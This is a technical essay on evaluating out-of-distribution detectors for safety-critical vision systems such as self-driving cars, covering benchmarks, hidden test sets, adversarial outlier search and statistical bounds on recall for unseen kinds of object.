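The car's classifier labels objects one at a time, so another part of the system first has to find each object and draw a box around it. If that part misses the mattress, the OOD detector has nothing to score. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that the standard benchmark for this task leaves such failures out of its calculation. With a model trained on street scenes, up to 59% of the outlier images produced no box at all. At 59%, a detector that flagged something in 90% of the remaining images would have responded to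 only 37% of all the outlier images.

The benchmark also contained objects from the normal classes, including people and dining tables. Montoya and colleagues removed the images containing these objects by hand and added more outliers. They then measured the share of labelled unknown objects that the systems both located and recognised as unknown. The average was about 14% for outliers that resembled the normal classes, such as laptops when the normal classes included televisions. For the outliers least like the normal data, tested with models trained on street scenes, the average was about 3% for detectors that use the classifier's output and 9% for those that use features.

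In image classification, outliers close to the normal classes are usually the hardest to detect. Here they were easier to find, although the models also misclassified them as normal objects more often. The models drew no box around most of the stranger objects. AUROC differed little between the groups because it is computed only on objects that got a box. A more sensitive setting could raise the 3% and 9% by producing more boxes, but it would also produce more boxes around nothing.

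A newer method, *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), checks each box with a second model that searches the image for objects of a named class. If the first model labels a box "potted plant" and the second finds no potted plant there, the system flags the object. At a 5% false alarm rate, it missed only 6.56% of outliers, and nearly all the false alarms came from mistakes by the first model. Some of the misses weren't real, as in one supposed outlier image where both models found a clearly visible bottle, which was a normal class. But the method can't catch a mattress that the first model doesn't draw a box around, because it only checks existing boxes.

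### Distance from the normal data in medical images

If recall rose steadily with distance from the normal data, a tester could measure it on close outliers and treat the result as a minimum for more distant ones. Medical images provide a test of this idea outside ordinary photographs. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 detectors in three medical fields and sorted the outliers by their difference from the normal images. For gallbladder operations, for example, the close outliers showed other kinds of surgery or other instruments, and the distant ones showed bowel polyps and eye surgery. The table gives the AUROC for close and then distant outliers:

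| Normal images | Features from all layers | Features and output combined (ViM) | Largest softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells under a microscope | 91.8%, 100.0% | 62.7%, 84.8% | 55.9%, 80.9% |
| Gallbladder operations | 97.1%, 98.5% | 81.1%, 55.3% | 50.2%, 32.5% |
| Brain scans | 99.5%, 100.0% | 98.4%, 100.0% | 53.5%, 78.5% |

Distant outliers were easier to detect than close ones among cells and brain scans. In the surgical videos, ViM did much worse on distant outliers than on close ones, and the softmax score fell well below chance. A tester therefore can't assume that a detector that catches subtle novelties will also catch obvious ones.

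The detector in the first column, which uses features from every layer, had two advantages that could make its ability look more general than it is. Its developers set each layer's weight using examples that included outliers from the same sources as the close outliers in the test. It also responded strongly to style. It separated images almost perfectly when the species, the scanner and the laboratory had all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type had changed. New objects in front of a car's camera are more like the changed cell type, because the camera stays the same.

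Rankings didn't carry over between fields either. Detectors based on features did best on medical images, while those based on the classifier's output did better on natural photographs. Krumpl and colleagues saw a similar difference between images from their sorting machine and those in ImageNet, and suggest that uniform images with little background produce more orderly features. A manufacturer that picks the top detector on a public benchmark may therefore get one of the weaker detectors for its own camera.

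### Why the training classes may not be enough

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* offers an explanation for many of these failures. A developer wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Detectors based on features instead measure whether the network's internal description of the input is unusual, and those based on the classifier's output measure how unsure the classifier is about which normal class to choose. Inputs from a different source often do have unusual features or leave the classifier unsure, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

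Dogs were a new class to a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, but its features for dogs looked like those for cats. More pictures of cats, airplanes and trucks wouldn't necessarily change this, and even many successful tests on buildings and furniture wouldn't reveal it.

A classifier's uncertainty can be a misleading sign of novelty. A normal photograph may contain objects from several classes, which gives the classifier good reason to be unsure. Detectors based on the classifier's output had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating such photographs from images of new classes. A classifier can also be very sure about something it has never seen. Across 14 networks, these detectors missed more than 60% of outliers on average at a 5% false alarm rate. Gutbrod and colleagues found that when a classifier labelled a surgical instrument "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on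 normal images and 94% on images of unfamiliar robotic instruments.

The researchers argue that none of several common remedies removes the cause. Combining features with the classifier's output helps only some networks on some outlier sets. The output is calculated from the features, so a dog and a cat with the same features also get the same output. Training with an extra class for "anything else" works if its examples resemble the outliers that come later, which is the assumption in dispute.

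Another remedy measures how much predictions vary across the models that fit the training data. With little data, many different models fit, and they may disagree about a mattress. As the data grow, the models that still fit become more alike. The researchers argue that with unlimited normal data the disagreement would vanish, and a detector relying on it would flag nothing even though outliers still existed. They saw detection get worse with more data when they varied only the last layer of a network. When the whole network varies, however, models that agree on every normal image can still disagree about a mattress, so more normal data need not remove all the disagreement.

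Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more of the features that matter. The researchers accept that this generally improves detection, and they recommend such networks to anyone who uses a classifier to detect outliers. But even with a very large network trained on images from the internet, a simple classifier trained on both normal images and outliers had an error (100% minus its AUROC) of over 5%. Practical detectors, which can't be trained on the outliers in advance, did worse.

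The last remedy is to model the normal data directly and flag whatever is improbable. The paper uses a one-dimensional example to show why this can be the wrong goal. Normal inputs and outliers both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect model of the normal data flags inputs far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, assigns lower probability to higher numbers and has an AUROC of about 92%, the best possible.

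This example also shows the danger of adapting a detector to the outliers at hand. If the next outliers are centred on −2, the perfect model still has an AUROC of 86%, while the wrong model's falls to about 8%. A developer who doesn't know the direction of future outliers would do better with the perfect model, even though it scores lower on the first set.

### Objections to this explanation

The argument is strongest against networks that have learned only the normal classes. A network that has learned from captions as well as images may represent dogs, mattresses and ice without any of them being a normal class. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight such models on their difficult outliers. Each model compares an image with the names of the normal classes and with a list of other names, and the detector calculates

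total similarity to normal names / total similarity to all names.

The detector flags an image if the normal share is low. The formula magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose a picture of a mattress has a raw similarity of 0.20 to "truck", the normal label, and 0.25 to "mattress". At the setting the researchers used, the normal share is less than 1%, so the detector flags the picture. If "mattress" isn't on the list and the closest other name is "sofa", with a similarity of 0.19, the normal share is about 73%, and the picture may pass.

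The researchers tried several lists. The figures are for the model that did best, at a 5% false alarm rate:

| Other names on the list | Outliers missed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| 5,000 general words unlike the normal classes | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the normal classes, suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the outliers | 6.0% |

The last row is good evidence against the claim that the features don't contain the difference. This model's features almost always contained it, even for images that people had mislabelled. But the detector could use the difference only when it was given the names, and nobody can name a novelty that nobody has thought of. The list of 19,600 suggestions is more realistic, and with it the detector still missed half. A car's developers could put "mattress" on a list, so the method may work much better for ordinary debris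 than it did for rare breeds and instruments.

A further objection is that a detector can be useful without being perfect. The car in the earlier hazard calculation needed 90% recall on novelty, which is possible even with some overlap between features. Outlier exposure can also help with objects missing from the training list, as Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues found with synthetic outliers in street scenes.

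The paper's own recommendation runs into the problem it describes. It urges researchers to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio

how likely the input is among outliers / how likely it is among normal inputs.

The developer can estimate the denominator of this fraction from data. Estimating the numerator requires some description of the outliers, which the developer doesn't have for novelty nobody anticipated. A better objective can stop a developer from measuring the wrong thing, but it doesn't supply this description.

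### Counting kinds instead of images

Since results vary so much between kinds of outlier, a claim about new kinds should rest on the number of kinds tested. Suppose the car's 1,000 outliers consist of ten kinds with 100 images each. The detector flags every image of nine kinds and 70 images of the tenth, overturned trailers. Recall over all the images is again 97%.

For a claim about new kinds, the engineers first need a standard, such as at least 90% recall on each kind. Nine of the ten kinds pass. If the ten were a random draw from all the kinds the car could meet, the 95% lower bound on the share p that would pass solves

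p¹⁰ + 10 × p⁹ × (1 − p) = 0.05.

The left-hand side is the chance that at least nine of ten kinds pass. The solution is about 61%, so the test is compatible with nearly four in ten new kinds failing. With 10,000 images of each kind instead of 100, the bound would still be 61%. Only more kinds can raise it:

| Kinds tested | Kinds that pass | Lower bound on the share of new kinds that would pass |
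|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 61% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 85% |
| 100 | 90 | 84% |
| 93 | 92 | 95% |

The average recall is also less certain than it looks. Its standard error is about 0.5 percentage points if the 1,000 images are treated as independent, but 3 points if the ten kinds are treated as the sample, because recall on one kind differs so much from recall on the rest. For estimating average recall on new kinds, the 1,000 images give about as much precision as 32 independent ones would.

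Published test sets differ greatly in how many classes their images come from. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that the standard error of a miss rate is at most 1 / (2√n) for n images. For the 5,879 images in NINCO, that is 0.7 percentage points. But those images come from only 64 classes, and if a detector tended to catch either all or none of a class, the standard error could be about 6 points. Fi-ImageNet-1k is better designed for claims about new kinds of outlier. It has only 655 images, but they come from 522 classes, so counting classes instead of images raises the limit only from 2.0 to 2.2 points.

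A high average recall over many kinds of outlier can still hide very low recall on one of them. The non-food test set of Krumpl and colleagues has 51 kinds with 500 images each. A detector that missed 90.6% of the wood pellets but caught everything else would have an average recall of 98.2%. A report that gives the worst kinds alongside the average is therefore more useful to a safety engineer than one that gives only the average.

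The bounds also assume a random draw of kinds. A hand-picked list isn't one, so even 61% could be too high.

Engineers can at least prevent tuning from inflating the number of kinds that pass by setting the threshold with nine kinds, measuring recall on the tenth, and repeating this until each kind has been left out once. A kind then passes only if the detector catches it without being tuned on examples of it. If nine kinds pass when all ten are available for tuning but only six pass when left out, the lower bound falls from 61% to about 30%.

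## Whether a tester can supply novelty the developer did not foresee

Leaving out one kind of outlier at a time during tuning doesn't make that kind new to the engineers, who collected all ten kinds themselves. They may have unknowingly chosen a network or a score that suits those ten. A manufacturer could instead have an independent party supply a secret test set, have an outside team introduce surprises during a trial, or use a program to search for inputs that fool the detector.

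### Road benchmarks with hidden objects

If a test set is public, developers can train on its outliers, and a high score is then weak evidence that a detector will recognize other kinds. To prevent this, *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) published only a few examples, asked developers to submit their programs, and ran them on images the developers hadn't received.

The three parts of Fishyscapes differ in how much they hide:

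| Part | Where the objects came from | What a developer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 12 classes, such as cats, sofas and boats, from the public Pascal VOC dataset | The list of classes and 30 sample images, but not the 1,000 test images |
| Lost & Found | An earlier dataset of real road hazards | 100 sample images; the 275 test images also come from that published dataset |
| Web | Recent internet images that a script found by keyword | Very little before the test |

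Only the web set contains objects that a developer couldn't look up. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, notes that the organisers withheld all of it. They planned to renew the set every three months and run the detectors already submitted on the new version, so each detector would face images that didn't exist when its developers submitted it. In the journal version of the paper, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2021) argue that a fixed dataset can never present truly unexpected inputs, and that over time it may favour methods that suit its objects.

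The 2019 paper compares two versions of the web set. The figures below are average precision, measured over pixels. Scoring pixels at random would give about 3%.

| Detector | March 2019 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the network's features | 78.9% | 41.9% |
| Nearest neighbours among the features | 50.4% | 36.5% |
| Extra class trained on unlabelled clutter | 52.9% | 56.8% |
| Variation across random versions of the network | 52.1% | 54.7% |
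| Largest softmax value | 17.7% | 17.8% |

The organisers' own detector came first in March but fifth in June. By then they had also improved how they blended objects into the scenes, adding motion blur and glow, and they attribute the drop to this change. Re-pasting the March objects with the new blending would have shown how much of the drop came from the change of objects. In January 2020 the organisers began pasting in ordinary cars and people as well, so that a detector that reacted to the pasting itself would raise false alarms.

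Even the web set depends on human choices. Somebody wrote the keywords, and the script looked for pictures with transparent backgrounds, which usually meant that somebody else had cut out the object and put it online. This process will find many animals and pieces of furniture, but probably no plates of ice on truck roofs.

### Public images with private labels

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) wanted more variety than earlier road benchmarks offered, so for *SegmentMeIfYouCan* they collected 100 web images with 26 types of unfamiliar object and 327 road images with 31 types of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. They published all the images but kept the labels private, so developers send their predictions to a server for scoring.

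This arrangement protects the test much less than the Fishyscapes web set does. A developer can look at every tree stump before designing the detector and label the images by hand. The organisers of WildDash, another driving benchmark, treat training on their test frames as cheating and remove such entries, but no rule can prevent what developers have seen from influencing their designs.

Chan and colleagues also ran the detectors on LostAndFound, the older hazard dataset, whose labels are public. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve:

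| Detector | New obstacle set, private labels | LostAndFound, public labels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 15.7% | 30.1% |
| Density of the network's features | 0.8% | 61.7% |
| Road inpainting | 52.6% | 83.0% |
| SynBoost | 70.3% | 81.8% |
| Outlier exposure for road scenes | 85.1% | 77.9% |

Nine of the 11 detectors did worse on the new set. The new set has private labels, but it also has snow, darkness and unfamiliar road surfaces, so the drop can't be attributed to the labels. Chan and colleagues blame the surfaces for the density method's poor results. To measure the effect of secrecy alone, an organiser would have to split one collection at random and publish half of it.

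The benchmark's standard procedure also sets each detector's threshold at the value that works best on the private labels, which a car wouldn't have. Even so, the best detector in 2021 found only 252 of the 388 obstacles, or 65%, under the most lenient matching rule the paper reports.

### What repeated submissions give away

A private test set becomes less private each time its owner returns a score. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true recall of 90%, to a test with 100 independent outliers. Each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 95.6% on average, by luck alone. With 1,000 outliers, it will score about 91.8%. Versions of one detector usually make similar errors, so the real gain would be smaller, though having many teams compete on a public leaderboard would increase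 it.

A developer who can choose the predictions can learn more. If changing the answer on one image raises the measured recall, that image contains an outlier. Organisers can make this harder by rounding the scores, limiting submissions and running the developers' programs themselves.

Fixed test sets also become less novel as researchers reuse them. *OoDIS* (2024) relabelled the images from SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost & Found for a new task. It allows developers to train with objects from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs that includes cows, horses and other animals. Animals are also among the anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 95.3% on Fishyscapes Static and 93.1% on Lost & Found. These impressive results are weak evidence about an object that nobody has published, because developers have known the test objects since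 2019.

### Surprises introduced by an outside team

In a benchmark of separate images, developers at least know that some images will contain outliers. In SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2019, developers didn't know when a change would come. Some teams built AI agents for settings such as Monopoly and a world based on Minecraft, while others designed changes to those settings and kept them secret. An agent played a series of games under the normal rules before the evaluators introduced a change.

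The programme sorted novelties into levels, from new objects and actions to changed environments, goals and events, a broader range than most tests of OOD detectors cover. A new rule in Monopoly can leave every piece and square looking familiar, much as ordinary cars in an unusual sequence can create a hazard on the road. The classification helps evaluators avoid testing only strange objects, but developers can also learn from it which kinds of change to prepare for.

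A result from this kind of trial would be hard to apply to a car that meets a mattress on the road, because in the trial the change persists from game to game and the agent can accumulate evidence. Suppose a detector flags 60% of changed games and 5% of normal games, with each game independent of the others. If the agent reports a novelty after at least three flags in ten games, it will report 99% of real changes and raise a false alarm in about 1% of unchanged series. A detector in a car has to catch the mattress the first time, when its recall is still 60%.

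### Searching for outliers that a detector accepts

A program can look for a detector's weaknesses without a person having to guess where they are. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, the researchers built a generator g that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. They then searched for images with a low detector score f, meaning images that the detector considers normal. The search draws z with a probability proportional to

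e^(−f(g(z))).

The program starts with a random z and changes it slightly at each step. If the new image has a lower score, the program keeps the change. If the score rises by d standard deviations of the normal images' scores, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−d), so it accepts a rise of 0.5 about 61% of the time and a rise of 3 about 5% of the time. Accepting some rises helps it escape from places where every small change raises the score. The researchers ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps for each test and kept the lowest-scoring image from each search.

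They used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as outliers. One generator moved, rotated and stretched existing pictures, and another changed their colours. A third was a GAN that they had trained on house numbers to produce new ones. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Detector | Ordinary test | Search over shape and position | Search over colour | Search with the GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
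| CSI, which learns features without class labels | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Distance between classifier features | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |

The three detectors looked almost equally good on the ordinary test, but the search showed that they weren't. It also found specific faults, such as the distance-based detector confidently accepting pink and cyan images, and its developers could now investigate why. CSI's good results on shape and colour should be read with some caution, because its training uses similar transformations.

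None of the figures from the searches estimates the share of novel inputs a detector would catch in use. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts one generated image in 1,000. A search that tried 2,000 independent images would have an 86% chance of finding at least one such failure, and would keep it as the result. The AUROC on the images kept by such searches could then be very poor, even though the detector catches 99.9% of what the generator normally produces.

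The search also didn't produce new kinds of object. A GAN trained on house numbers makes more house numbers, so the only surprise is which ones the detector accepts. To search for unfamiliar road debris, a tester would need a generator that can already make it.

### Generating outliers near the normal data

Mukhoti and colleagues make their artificial outliers by training a GAN on the normal images and changing its objective. They reward it for images that look similar to normal ones but make several classifiers disagree. The disagreement is

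entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

Entropy is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many classes. If one network is certain that an object is a truck and another is certain that it is a cyclist, their average prediction is split evenly and the disagreement is 0.69. If both networks give truck and cyclist 50% each, the average prediction is the same but the disagreement is zero.

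On ImageNet, the generated outliers were harder to detect than those in ImageNet-O, a standard set of difficult photographs. The best of four large networks had an AUROC of 91.4% on ImageNet-O and 84.7% on the generated images, and the weakest had 84.9% and 77.0% respectively. Many of the generated images are jumbles of patches from normal classes, with no recognisable object.

For safety testing, the image filter is a more serious weakness than the images' odd appearance. The researchers keep an ImageNet outlier only if the networks' disagreement about it is between 0.4 and 0.8, partly to exclude images that belong to a normal class. But if every network gives a mattress 0.97 for "truck", the disagreement is zero and the filter discards the image. The test would leave out novelties that all the networks misclassify with the same confidence, which may be the ones a detector most needs to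 catch.

### Edge cases from language models

Language models can propose situations in words, so they aren't limited to variations on one collection of images. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used two such models to test a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles while avoiding obstacles. One model writes a layout, the other criticises it, and the first revises it. If the robot fails often enough in simulation, the program prompts for similar layouts, and otherwise it prompts for layouts unlike recent ones.

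The researchers generated 512 layouts and ran each 50 times. They found more critical scenarios this way than by placing obstacles at random. In the worst layout, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, the robot had 89 collisions in 50 runs. They present the method as a way to find unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3 of ISO 21448) and move them to the known hazardous ones (Area 2).

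That description fits if "unknown" includes new combinations of known factors. The researchers had already specified that a layout could have up to ten movable obstacles and 20 tiles, and they instructed the models to produce difficult arrangements, such as walls of obstacles. The models could find an arrangement that nobody had thought of, but they couldn't introduce a wet floor or a dog. The system under test was a navigation program, so the results don't show whether an OOD detector would have flagged anything.

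The researchers also observed that small language models can get stuck on a few themes, and that a model criticising its own scenarios showed confirmation bias, so they used a different model as the critic. Larger models may repeat themselves less, but they too learn from what people have written. For instance, some of the objects ChatGPT proposed for Ilyas and colleagues were already in test sets that people had made.

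### What a blind test measures

A developer's expectations affect a detector's score for an object, such as a mattress, only through the training data, the settings and the choice of method. If a tester keeps the outliers secret until the detector is final, a high test score can't come from tuning those choices to the test. This is an improvement over a developer's own test set.

The tester's expectations still determine what is in the test. A blind test measures recall on the outliers that its tester or generator tends to produce. Keeping the list of outliers secret doesn't add things that people seldom think of, such as a light haze. The tester can supply what is unknown to the model and the developer, but not the other kinds of "unknown" distinguished earlier.

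Developers and testers may also share more data, tools and assumptions than they realise. The papers on Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan have two authors in common, and both benchmarks define an unfamiliar object as one outside the Cityscapes classes. A tester in another company may use the same public photographs and image generator as the developer. If that generator can't draw ice convincingly, neither the training outliers nor the secret test will include a realistic plate of ice.

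Once the developer has seen the objects that the detector missed and corrected it, the tester needs new objects that the developer has not seen. Even with new objects every time, a detector that has a 20% chance of passing each test has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five, so a safety case should report every attempt.

### Comparing lists from several testers

A tester can't see what is missing from their own list, but comparing it with other testers' lists can reveal gaps. Suppose five testers, working separately, each list 100 kinds of object that a car might meet. If 150 kinds appear on only one list, each tester has listed an average of 30 kinds that the other four missed. A sixth tester of the same sort would probably add somewhat fewer than 30. If only ten kinds appear on a single list, a sixth tester would add an average of two at most. Engineers could also apply capture-recapture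 to the lists, as they would to two detectors.

The kinds of object that only one of the five testers listed are especially useful for testing the detector, because the other four were trying to think of unusual objects and missed them. Suppose the detector reaches 90% recall on 95% of the kinds that all five testers listed, but on 70% of those that only one listed. The 70% figure is a better forecast for the new kinds on a sixth tester's list. The difference would also suggest that objects that come to mind easily are easier to detect, so a test made up of them would overestimate the detector's performance on other objects.

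This comparison can make the remaining gap look too small. If all five testers ask the same language model for ideas, their lists will overlap heavily and seem almost complete, but the overlap can't reveal an object that none of them could have thought of. The manufacturer should therefore choose testers with different knowledge, such as a motorway recovery crew, an insurance assessor and a driver from another climate, and have them write their lists before they use any shared tool.

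Recordings from the road can then show how much the lists missed. Suppose reviewers who don't rely on the detector's flags find 40 independent novelties, and 28 of them belong to kinds on at least one list. The lists then cover about 70% of the novelty the fleet meets, with a 95% lower bound of about 56%. If the detector's recall on listed kinds is 97% on the road as well as in the test, its recall on all novelty is at least about 54% (97% of 56%), even if it misses every kind the testers didn't list.
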